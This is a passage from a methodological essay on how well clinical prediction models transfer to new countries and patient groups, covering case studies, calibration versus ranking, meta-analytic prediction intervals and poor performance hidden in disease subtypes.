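*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024) is often cited as proof that such models don't generalise. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission four weeks after starting treatment in a drug trial. They used data on 1,513 patients from five trials, which had recruited at 194 sites on four continents. Their model was a logistic regression with penalties that shrink weak predictors' weights, and it started from 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood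 tests. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| Test patients | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

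Two thirds of the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.54 happened within the trials, when Chekroud and colleagues moved from the training patients to other patients in the same trial. That part is overfitting, which is unsurprising with 217 predictors and, in the smallest trial, 99 patients of whom 24 went into remission. Testing on a different trial lowered balanced accuracy by a further 0.06. It had little room to fall by then, because 0.60 was already weak.

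Training on four trials didn't help the model predict outcomes in the fifth. This suggests that varied training data isn't always enough, although four trials with a total of 1,000 to 1,400 patients don't provide much variety. The results were similar with random forests and with other definitions of improvement, including a continuous one, so the choice of threshold probably didn't cause the failure, even though remission rates ranged from 24.2% to 47.4% across the trials.

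Chekroud and colleagues tested their models on held-out trials rather than held-out countries. Each trial was international, so a country in the test trial may also have supplied training patients. The trials differed mainly in whom they recruited: teenagers, older adults, adults in their first episode, and two groups of adults with long-standing illness. Predictions did not carry over reliably even between the most similar trials. The study is therefore strong evidence that these predictions are a poor guide to how patients respond to antipsychotic drugs, but only indirect evidence about how well models perform in new countries.

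### A model that kept its ranking and lost its calibration

Some models appear to perform well in a new country. Joshi, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, trained models on 13,260 patients in a US cancer registry and tested them unchanged on 505 patients from one hospital in China. They measured ranking with the C-index, an extension of the AUC to survival times that gives the probability that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner has the higher predicted risk. Their preferred model, a random forest adapted to survival data, had a C-index of 0.740 in the American patients and 0.782 (0.720 to 0.844) in the Chinese patients.

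The predicted risks were far too high compared with the observed deaths. Joshi and colleagues describe the calibration as good after one year and worse later, but they compare survival, which is close to 100% in the first year, so errors in predicted deaths look small.

| Years after diagnosis | Predicted to have died | Had died | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 5.1% | 2.9 |
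| 5 | 22.9% | 10.5% | 2.2 |

The model overestimated the risk of death two- to threefold from the start. The one-year ratio is based on about seven deaths, so it could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The observed figures account for patients whose follow-up ended early. Joshi and colleagues also report the five-year death rate as a simple count without this adjustment, which was 9.1%, with a ratio of 2.5. At five years, using the model in China was hardly better than treating no one.

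In the Chinese cohort, 88.1% of patients had stage IA cancer, the earliest stage in the study, compared with 52.9% in the registry, and 46.1% had tumours smaller than a centimetre, compared with 6.0%. The model already used stage, size and age as predictors, so something else must explain why it overestimated the risk. The registry includes diagnoses from as far back as 1975, when treatment was worse, and has no data on smoking, general fitness or tumour mutations. Patients who have surgery at one hospital may also be healthier than patients in a registry that covers whole regions.

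A cohort like this can show that the model's predicted risk is too high overall, because 46 deaths are clearly fewer than the 116 predicted. It also gives a rough test of how well the model ranks patients with very small tumours by risk. It has too few patients to test the model in stage II disease (18 cases) or in cancer that had reached the lymph nodes (15 cases). About a quarter of the American patients had stage II cancer, and doctors need the prediction more for these patients. Because the cohort came from a single hospital in China, the test also can't distinguish effects of the country from effects of that hospital.

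Even the higher C-index is hard to interpret, because a cohort with many tiny tumours and a few large ones might be easier to rank. The model-based benchmark described earlier would show whether this explains the difference.

### A test in Korea with a different definition of disease

In a study of fatty liver disease, the outcome being predicted differed between the American and Korean data. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model*, trained eleven algorithms on an American health survey, using age, waist size, diabetes, high blood pressure and a ratio of two blood fats as predictors. They chose a variant of the random forest because it scored highest on 1,184 Americans, with an AUC of 0.879. That figure is probably a little too high because they used the same people to choose the algorithm. Its AUC on 13,944 Koreans was 0.822,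 and three of the other algorithms did better there.

The American survey had measured liver fat with an ultrasound device. The Korean survey had not, so the team counted people as cases if they scored 36 or more on a formula. The formula multiplies the ratio of two liver enzymes by 8, adds the body mass index, and adds 2 points for diabetes and 2 for being a woman. A woman with a body mass index of 25 and equal enzyme levels scores 35 without diabetes and counts as healthy, but with diabetes she scores 37 and counts as a case.

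Diabetes is also one of the model's five predictors, and waist size is closely related to body mass index. The Korean test therefore largely measured whether waist size and diabetes can predict a score that combines weight and diabetes, which could make the AUC too high. But the difference between the two definitions could make it too low. The median score on the formula was 38.5 in the American training data, so the Korean rule would have classed more than half of those people as ill, while only 26.8% had the disease under the American definition.

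The formula comes from Korean research and may suit Koreans better than Americans. Even so, 0.822 and 0.879 aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The large Korean sample (13,944 people) doesn't solve this, because its narrow confidence interval (0.815 to 0.829) is for agreement with the formula. Liver scans of a few hundred Koreans would have been a better test.

*Multimodal artificial intelligence for cross-population prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events* (2026) reports external AUCs of 0.89 to 0.92, with stable calibration, for a model that combines heart ultrasound, electrocardiograms and blood markers. The data came from five cohorts, some of which lacked part of these inputs. A hospital can't tell from this range how well the model performed in any one country.

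### Maternal risk in Nigeria and the record for hypertension

Few of these tests include African patients. The review *Maternal Risk Prediction Models in Africa* found limited external validation across different settings. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one such test, from a late-2026 study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The researchers trained a combination of several algorithms on Asian datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

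The AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865 (0.822 to 0.905). At a threshold that correctly classifies 80% of low-risk women, sensitivity fell from 95.7% to 74.5%, so the model would miss about 26 of every 100 high-risk women instead of 4. The expected calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.234.

"Fail" fairly describes the calibration but is too strong for the ranking, since an AUC of 0.865 would be good for many clinical models. The AUC before testing in Nigeria may also have been too high. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records, more than the 1,524 records from outside Nigeria that they used, and public datasets with so many copies deserve the same suspicion as the Kaggle stroke data. The result also depended heavily on the source of the training data. Models trained on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while models trained on another reached 0.816, and there was no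 way to know which to choose without the Nigerian records.

Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was 0.581 (confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), and the model flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. Yesil treats these women as diabetic, but having glucose in the top third does not mean a woman has diabetes. The confidence interval is wide, and a model that uses glucose has more difficulty ranking women with similar glucose levels, so the low AUC alone does not show that the model has a particular fault in this group.

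*Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) combined six systematic reviews covering 162 models that predict who will develop high blood pressure. Of the 94 models with usable information, only 21 had been externally validated, and only 7 of all 162 had been externally validated more than once. The share with any external validation was 27.3% for traditional statistical models and 8.7% for machine learning models. AUC was often 0.05 to 0.10 lower in external tests than in development, and the models tended to overestimate risk.

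The Framingham hypertension model has had the most tests (17), with AUCs from 0.537 to 0.840. The Norwegian result of 0.79 mentioned earlier is near the top of that range. Most of the tests took place in Europe, North America and Asia, with one in Brazil and none in Africa. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo also found no study of whether using any of the models improves patients' health.

The usual loss of 0.05 to 0.10 was measured on models that researchers chose to retest, which are probably among the better ones. It also combines tests in new countries with tests in new groups from the same country. Case mix may account for part of the loss, as in the trial data on heart models.

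### Which models travel, and what the tests leave unresolved

In new countries, the models' ranking of patients by risk worsened less than the accuracy of their predicted risks. The lung cancer model ranked patients as well as before but predicted more than twice the actual risk of death. The hypertension models lost some ranking ability and usually overestimated the risk. In the Nigerian test, AUC fell moderately and calibration error rose fivefold. A foreign model is therefore safer for a hospital that wants to put patients in order, for example to decide whom to test first when tests are scarce, than for one that needs a threshold such as "treat above 10%".

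The predictors that still worked in other countries were closely tied to the disease or its cause. Failed treatment is direct evidence about a patient's bacteria. A child's age was the strongest predictor of anaemia in most of the 16 countries, and the size of a lung tumour affects how dangerous it is everywhere. Education, employment, household wealth and the number of daily contacts are indirect measures of diet, exposure and access to care, and what they measure varies from place to place. In schizophrenia, even detailed clinical data predicted little, so models had little accuracy to lose in a new country.

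Simple models also performed at least as well as complex ones abroad. Logistic regression was the best pooled model for tuberculosis and most often the best model in held-out countries for anaemia. In Nigeria, according to Yesil, it kept its performance better than the complex combinations did. All of these models used modest amounts of tabular data. The results may differ for scans and tissue slides, where logistic regression on the raw image is not a serious option.

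These patterns come from a handful of studies that differ in disease, size and quality, so they are only a starting point for choosing a model. Shao and colleagues say the performance losses they saw could come from different links between predictors and resistance, unrecorded fluoroquinolone use, changes over the years, or different laboratory tests, and that they couldn't separate these causes with their study design. The anaemia surveys, which date from 2008 to 2024, and the lung cancer study, which has only one Chinese hospital, have the same problem.

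Researchers could reduce this uncertainty without new patients by calculating the model-based benchmark and comparing cohorts from the same years. A fair comparison of local and foreign models also requires keeping some hospitals in each country out of training. Otherwise, the local model has the advantage of being tested at hospitals whose data it was trained on.

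## Average performance, variation between countries, and the range to expect in a new one

Leave-one-country-out validation produces one result per country, and abstracts usually condense these into a single figure. In this hypothetical example, one model is tested in four countries.

| Country | Patients tested | With the disease | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
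| B | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| C | 600 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| D | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

A paper could truthfully report any of four figures from this table:

- 86%, the mean of the four sensitivities weighted by the number of patients tested
- 73%, the pooled value, because the model flagged 880 of all 1,200 ill patients
- 70%, the unweighted mean of the four countries
- 50%, the result in the worst country

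The patient-weighted mean is the highest of the three averages because country A supplies 80% of its weight, mostly through healthy people who provide no information about sensitivity. The pooled value describes the ill patients in this dataset and would rise if A had recruited more of them. A pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC in every single country, as when a model with an AUC of 0.65 in each of two countries scored 0.80 on the pooled data. The unweighted mean is the most relevant average for a hospital in a fifth country, but it doesn't show how far that country might be from the average. The worst country's result gives some idea, but it depends partly on chance and on how many countries the researchers tested.

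### Separating real variation from chance

Results differ between countries even if the model works equally well in all of them, because each test uses a limited number of patients. Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way of combining studies, separates this sampling error from real differences. It assumes that the model's true AUCs in different countries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed AUC in each country is the true value plus a sampling error, whose typical size is the standard error.

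Suppose a model's AUCs in five countries are 0.72, 0.76, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.03. The mean is 0.79 and the variance of the five results is 0.0026. Sampling error accounts for 0.03², or 0.0009, which leaves 0.0017 for τ², the variance of the true AUCs between countries. Their estimated standard deviation is √0.0017, or 0.041. When the countries have different standard errors, each result's weight in the mean is 1/(τ² + its squared standard error). If τ² is large, a country with 300 patients counts for nearly as much as one with 30,000.

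I² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, in this example 0.0017/0.0026, or 65%. Many papers report only I², but it doesn't measure how much performance varies. With a hundred times as many patients in each country, the standard errors would shrink to 0.003 and I² would rise above 99%, although the true AUCs would vary as much as before. Riley and colleagues recommend a prediction interval instead.

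The two intervals for the example are calculated as follows:

- The 95% confidence interval is the mean ± t × SE, where SE is the standard error of the mean, here √(0.0026/5) = 0.023. The factor t comes from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of countries, and is 2.78. The interval is 0.73 to 0.85.
- The 95% prediction interval is the mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²), with two degrees of freedom fewer than the number of countries, so t is 3.18. The interval is 0.64 to 0.94.

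The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval shows where the true AUC in a new, similar country is likely to be. Adding countries shrinks the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the real variation between countries. QRISK2, the heart-risk score, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 364 British general practices, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

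Analysts usually do these calculations on the log odds of the AUC, because an AUC can't exceed 1. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (Cortez-Sandoval, Eras Lévano and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies of people with diabetes this way. The mean AUC was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.71 and a prediction interval of 0.54 to 0.81. The confidence interval suggests modest but dependable performance, whereas the prediction interval means that performance in a new study could range from nearly useless to good.

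### Fourteen tests of one model

De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of test cohort. Their model predicts whether a patient with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain from a burst artery, will die or be left severely disabled. It uses age, high blood pressure, clinical condition on admission, the amount of blood on the scan, and the size and position of the aneurysm (the bulge that burst). The data came from 11,931 patients in 14 studies on four continents. The team left out one study at a time. These are eight of the 14 results, with the model-based benchmark, the AUC to expect if the predicted risks were exactly right:

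| Study left out | Patients | AUC | Benchmark AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| Tirilazad | 3,552 | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.38 | 0.91 |
| HHU | 60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −1.40 | 1.17 |
| Chicago | 75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| IHAST | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
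| IMASH | 327 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The mean AUC over all 14 studies was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78. Performance varied so much between studies that a team with only the SHOP data would have judged the model excellent, and one with only the IMASH data would have abandoned it.

De Winkel and colleagues report I² (92%) but no prediction interval, which can be estimated from their published results. The standard deviation of the true AUCs is about 0.067 and the standard error of the mean is about 0.020. With 14 studies, t is 2.18, so the interval is 0.74 ± 2.18 × 0.070, or about 0.59 to 0.89. The same calculation on the log-odds scale gives 0.55 to 0.87. The model has roughly a 70% chance of a true AUC above 0.70 in a new study of this kind. Including IMASH widens the interval, but even without it the lower end would be only about 0.63.

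The calibration intercepts averaged −0.06, close to the ideal of 0, but ranged from −1.40 to 0.75. The estimated prediction interval for the intercept in a new study, based on the same published figures, is roughly −1.3 to 1.2. If the model predicts a 20% risk of a bad outcome, which is about the overall rate among patients, the true risk is 6% with an intercept of −1.3 and 45% with an intercept of 1.2. There is only about a one in four chance that the intercept in a new study will be between −0.2 and 0.2, which would put the true risk at 17% to 23%.

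The reported range of calibration slopes, 0.53 to 1.31, is too narrow, because it omits the slope of 0.10 for IMASH.

The gap between the observed AUC and the benchmark measures the fault in the model. De Winkel and colleagues treat it as the effect of case mix, and so attribute the low AUCs in IMASH, Leeds and Chicago to case mix. IMASH's benchmark was 0.78, against an AUC of 0.77 in development, so its patients should have been as easy to rank as the training patients, and case mix explains none of the drop to 0.52. Aneurysm size and position were missing for everyone in IMASH and were filled in statistically, but the same was true of Chicago, where the AUC was 0.73. In IHAST, every patient arrived in good clinical condition and the benchmark was only 0.68, so case mix explains the entire drop.

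### Why calibration varies more than ranking

In 2022, a team tested eight models and scores that predict death in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19: de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. Their data covered 46,914 patients in 18 countries, divided into 27 clusters, some of them countries and others single hospitals or cohorts. Missing predictors kept them from testing every model in every cluster. The four models that ranked patients best had these results, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets:

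| Model | Clusters | AUC | Observed/expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 0.71 (0.21–2.39) |
| Wang clinical model | 24 | 0.77 (0.63–0.87) | 0.65 (0.23–1.89) |
| Xie model | 9 | 0.75 (0.58–0.86) | 0.96 (0.21–4.28) |
| Hu model | 16 | 0.74 (0.41–0.92) | 0.61 (0.15–2.48) |

The Wang model uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, so the team could test it in 24 clusters across 16 countries. In a new cluster, it would probably rank patients by risk somewhere between poorly and well, but for every 100 deaths it predicted, anywhere from 23 to 189 patients might die. The Xie model has the best average calibration, with 96 deaths for every 100 predicted, but the widest prediction interval. It predicted too many deaths in some places and too few in others, so its average doesn't show how accurate it would be at a particular hospital.

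Some of the Wang model's average error may come from a wrong intercept. The developers had not published the intercept, so de Jong and colleagues had to reconstruct it from a chart. A mistake there would make the predictions too high or too low in every cluster, but it would not explain why the errors differed so much between clusters.

Van Calster and colleagues note that differences between places generally harm calibration more than ranking. A shift in everyone's risk, as in the earlier example of two countries with different prevalence, leaves the AUC unchanged, but the observed-to-expected ratio reflects the full shift. Among the covid-19 cohorts, mortality ranged from 4% at a hospital in Brazil to 47% at one in China. Differences in treatment, admission policy and the timing of the outbreak all affect mortality, and a model that uses only age and two diagnoses can't account for them.

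A deep vein thrombosis model that Riley and colleagues describe shows the same pattern across 12 studies and 10,014 patients. On average it predicted 102 clots for every 100 found, but the prediction interval ran from 38 to 272. The interval for its AUC was narrow, at 0.64 to 0.73.

Calibration slopes can be more consistent between countries. The Wang model's slope averaged 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66, so its predictions were too extreme almost everywhere. Because this error is similar in every country, it is much easier to correct than one that varies by country.

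### When a review combines different models

A prediction interval is harder to interpret if each study tested a different model. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of models that predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Only six studies, with seven models, included an external validation. Average sensitivity in these external validations was 0.68 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.83, prediction interval 0.25 to 0.94).

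The lower limit of the 95% prediction interval is a sensitivity of 0.25, at which a model would miss 75% of cases. There is about a 2.5% chance of a result below that limit, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the worst case. The lowest sensitivity they list for the seven models is 0.47. The interval extends further down because the formula allows for the uncertainty of an estimate from so few results.

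The seven models used different predictors, from routine records to genetic material in the blood, and Liu and colleagues used the threshold each model's developers preferred. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The interval therefore reflects differences between models, thresholds and places, and doesn't show how one model at a fixed threshold would perform in a new country.

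### Two heart-risk equations across regions

Not every large international test finds wide variation. *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026) tested the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations and their European counterpart, SCORE2, on 44 observational cohorts and 18 randomised trials. The PREVENT test included 6.4 million people, of whom 293,737 had a cardiovascular event over an average follow-up of 5.1 years. The two sets of equations ranked patients and matched observed risks about equally well, with "generally good performance across regions".

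These results are much better than the covid-19 results, plausibly because doctors have measured the main causes of heart disease for decades, whereas covid-19 treatment changed within months and the models were developed from first-wave data. But Neuen and colleagues compared broad groups: North America, Europe, "Asia/other" and trials that spanned several regions. Good average calibration in "Asia/other" could hide one country where predicted risks are twice what they should be and another where they are half. A prediction interval for the observed-to-expected ratio across individual cohorts would be more useful to a clinic in one Asian country.

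The two equations also aren't interchangeable, even though they perform similarly. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a comparison of American and European advice on cholesterol, notes that the equations predict different outcomes and were calibrated to different populations. A 10% risk from one is therefore not the same as a 10% risk from the other, and doctors can't transfer a treatment threshold between them. SCORE2 also has separate versions for four European risk regions, so part of its good calibration in Europe comes from adjustments already built into it.

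### How many countries are enough

To see what more countries would add to the five-country example, suppose the mean AUC stays at 0.79, τ² at 0.0017 and the standard error of each result at 0.03.

| Countries | t for the prediction interval | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.66–0.92 | 0.15 to above 1 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.58–1.00 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.64–0.94 |
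| 10 | 2.31 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.69–0.89 |
| 15 | 2.16 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.70–0.88 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.70–0.88 |

With three countries, the prediction interval for a model's performance in a new country runs from ranking patients backwards to ranking them perfectly. With five, it still runs from poor to excellent. Most of the narrowing happens by the tenth country, and after the fifteenth, adding more countries narrows it only slightly.

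Real intervals from few countries are even less reliable, because the table is based on a correct estimate of τ². Even if sampling error were negligible, the true standard deviation between countries could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five countries. It could be up to 6.3 times the estimate with three countries, and up to 1.6 times with 15. If a few countries give similar results by chance, the estimate of τ² can be zero. The prediction interval is then nearly as narrow as the confidence interval, so close agreement between three countries is weak evidence that a model will work in a fourth.

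Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios and counted how often the 95% prediction interval included the true result of a new study. When real variation between studies was ten times as large as sampling error and the studies were of equal size, the interval included the true result about 95% of the time with five or more studies. When real variation and sampling error were equally large, it did so 93% of the time with five studies, 88% with ten and 95% only with 100.

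Newer methods produce 95% prediction intervals with coverage closer to 95%. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that their method typically achieves this with more than three studies, because it allows for uncertainty in the between-study variance, τ². *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) takes a similar approach.

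Prediction intervals that cover 95% of the true distribution on average can vary widely in how much each one covers. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by simulation in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. In meta-analyses of five studies, about 60% of the intervals from one of the better methods covered more than 99% of the distribution, so they were far too wide, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. The average was near 95%, but individual intervals were rarely close to that, and a reader can't tell from a published interval how much it covers.

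Mátrai and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a prediction interval from fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. The Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews sets the minimum at five. The stricter limit makes more sense when a hospital will act on a single interval. Few clinical models have results from 15 countries, so most multi-country papers would do better to list each country's result with its confidence interval and leave out the prediction interval.

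The ranking argument used earlier for a fourth hospital also gives a simple check that requires neither τ² nor a normal distribution. After k countries, the next country's result has a (k − 1)/(k + 1) chance of falling between the lowest and highest so far. That chance is 50% after three countries, 87% after the 14 haemorrhage studies, and 95% only after 39 countries.

### Countries are not a random sample

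All of these calculations assume that the tested countries and the new one come from the same distribution. But countries are not selected at random, and those in a study usually have digital records, research staff and contacts with the developers. The 18 countries in the covid-19 study included none in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. A prediction interval from that study therefore gives little information about performance at a hospital in Malawi or Bangladesh, however many patients it is based on.

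The results also need to be independent, and often they aren't. Seven of the 27 covid-19 clusters were Iowa hospitals in the same hospital group, so they provide much less information about new countries than seven countries would. The range calculated from all 27 clusters is for a new cluster, which might be another hospital in a country already tested. The haemorrhage results have a similar limitation because their clusters were studies rather than countries. Any two of the 14 refitted models also shared training data from at least 12 studies.

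Defenders of the method reply that the sample doesn't have to be literally random if, before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect the new country to do better or worse than the others. This assumption is reasonable for a Belgian hospital considering a model tested in 15 European countries, but not for a country with fewer doctors, older equipment or much later diagnosis than any of those tested. In such a country, the true range is probably wider and lower than the interval.

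Selection can also make an interval too wide. Several of the haemorrhage studies were trials with strict entry rules, and their patients may differ more from one another than patients at ordinary hospitals do. A model's performance could therefore vary less across new hospitals that admit everyone than the 14 results suggest.

Researchers can examine part of the problem by testing whether performance depends on something measurable, such as a country's income or the share of patients who die. If it does, a single interval for all countries is misleading. De Jong and colleagues fitted a model with country as a predictor of performance and found the highest AUC in Israel. But the Israeli data came from 25 patients, two of whom died, so the result shows little about Israel.

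The most direct remedy is to test models where data are scarce. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, did this for covid-19 models with patients from low- and middle-income countries. Where such data don't exist, reports should name the countries whose data produced the interval, so that a hospital elsewhere can judge whether its setting is similar.

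## Why an overall result can conceal poor performance on a disease subtype

When a model does worse in a new country, a different mix of disease subtypes may be the cause. Overall sensitivity is the average of the subtype sensitivities, weighted by each subtype's share of patients with the disease. Suppose a model flags 95% of patients with the common form of a disease and 50% of those with a rare form. If the rare form makes up 10% of cases in country 1 and 40% in country 2, overall sensitivity is 90.5% in country 1 and 77% in country 2, even though the model's sensitivity for each form is the same in both.

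| Per 1,000 patients with the disease | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common form | 900 | 600 |
| Of these, missed | 45 | 30 |
| Rare form | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, missed | 50 | 200 |
| Overall sensitivity | 90.5% | 77% |

For each form, the model finds the same share of cases in both countries, but someone who saw only the bottom row might blame the scanners or the staff in country 2. In country 1, the rare form accounts for a tenth of the cases but more than half of the missed ones, which the good overall figure does not show.

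The mix can also change which model looks better. A second model that finds 90% of cases of each form would do slightly worse than the first in country 1 (90% against 90.5%) and 13 percentage points better in country 2.

If a study reports results for each subtype, a hospital can estimate how a model will perform on its own mix of cases. If a quarter of its cases are the rare form, the first model should find 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 84%, of all its cases. If the model finds only 75% in a local test, the subtype mix doesn't explain the 9-point shortfall.

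The overall AUC is a weighted mean of the subtype AUCs too, provided that each subtype is compared with the same patients without the disease. Specificity is a weighted mean over the conditions those patients have instead. For example, a swollen leg without a clot could be due to a torn muscle or a skin infection, and a model might correctly rule out a clot far more often in patients with one than in patients with the other.

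### A brain-haemorrhage detector

Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, compared a commercial program that looks for bleeding in head scans with the radiologists' reports on 48,208 scans. The reports described a bleed in 3,136 of them. These are the sensitivities from their conference abstract:

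| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All | 81.5% |
| Acute (recent) | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| In one compartment of the head | 77.8% |
| In several compartments | 93.6% |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product based on a sensitivity of 93.6%, compared with 81.5% overall in practice. The mix of bleed sizes alone could explain the difference. If every bleed was either small or large, the lower figure implies that about 30% were large, and the same program would reach 93.6% on a set of scans in which 89% of the bleeds were large. But specificity was higher in practice than in the clearance data (97.4% against 92.3%), so a stricter threshold for flagging bleeds could also have lowered the sensitivity.

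Errors in the labels are another possible cause. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the diagnoses from the reports, with a specificity of 97% in a check on 100 reports. If it wrongly recorded a bleed in just 0.5% of the roughly 45,000 scans without one, that would add about 225 false cases. The program would have been right to clear nearly all of them, and its true sensitivity would be about 88%.

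Other tests found different weak points. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that the product Viz.ai ICH found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Chavoshi and colleagues' program found 96% of bleeds in the ventricles. Reviews also disagree about subarachnoid bleeds, which are on the surface of the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that commercial programs found 84% of them, one of their lowest sensitivities, while *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports 95%, one of the highest. A hospital therefore needs subtype results for the product it plans to buy, because a general list of difficult bleeds won't be much help.

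Sensitivity can also depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a program found 80.6% of bleeds when the doctor suspected a bleed and 94.1% when the doctor suspected a blocked artery. The bleeds in the two groups may well have differed in size or type.

### Subtypes that nobody labelled

These comparisons are possible only if someone has recorded the subtype. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised groups of cases on which a model may do badly, and describes three ways of finding such groups.

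One way to find poor performance on a subtype is to list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. A radiologist did this for the hip fracture model from Adelaide, which had an AUC of 0.99. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% across all 643 fractures, but 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Fractures through the neck made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed. This method can only find problems with subtypes that someone thought to list.

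In the second method, an expert looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients who have one have already been treated. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who need the diagnosis most. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, which would give a weighted mean of 0.91, so the three AUCs probably don't come from exactly the same images, but the gap between the two groups is far too large for that to matter.

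The third method is to have an algorithm group the cases by the features the network computed from each image, then check whether any group has an unusually high error rate. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The method didn't work on a set of bone X-rays, where the two groups had nearly the same mix of subtypes.

*Hidden Stratification* also shows that a model can perform poorly on a common subtype. On bone X-rays, the model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of the abnormal cases. The original labels marked only 60% of the cases with this disease as abnormal, so the model learned from many wrong labels.

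*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't affect its answer, so grouping cases by the network's own features may miss the difference that causes the errors. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding subgroups when the records that would define them are missing or incomplete.

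### Measures for models that name several subtypes

Some models name the subtype instead of only detecting the disease. This table, called a confusion matrix, shows how a hypothetical model sorts 1,000 ovarian tumours into three types, choosing the most probable type for each. Borderline tumours have some features of cancer but don't invade the surrounding tissue.

| True type | Named benign | Named borderline | Named invasive | Correct |
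|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (800) | 770 | 10 | 20 | 96% |
| Borderline (50) | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| Invasive (150) | 10 | 5 | 135 | 90% |

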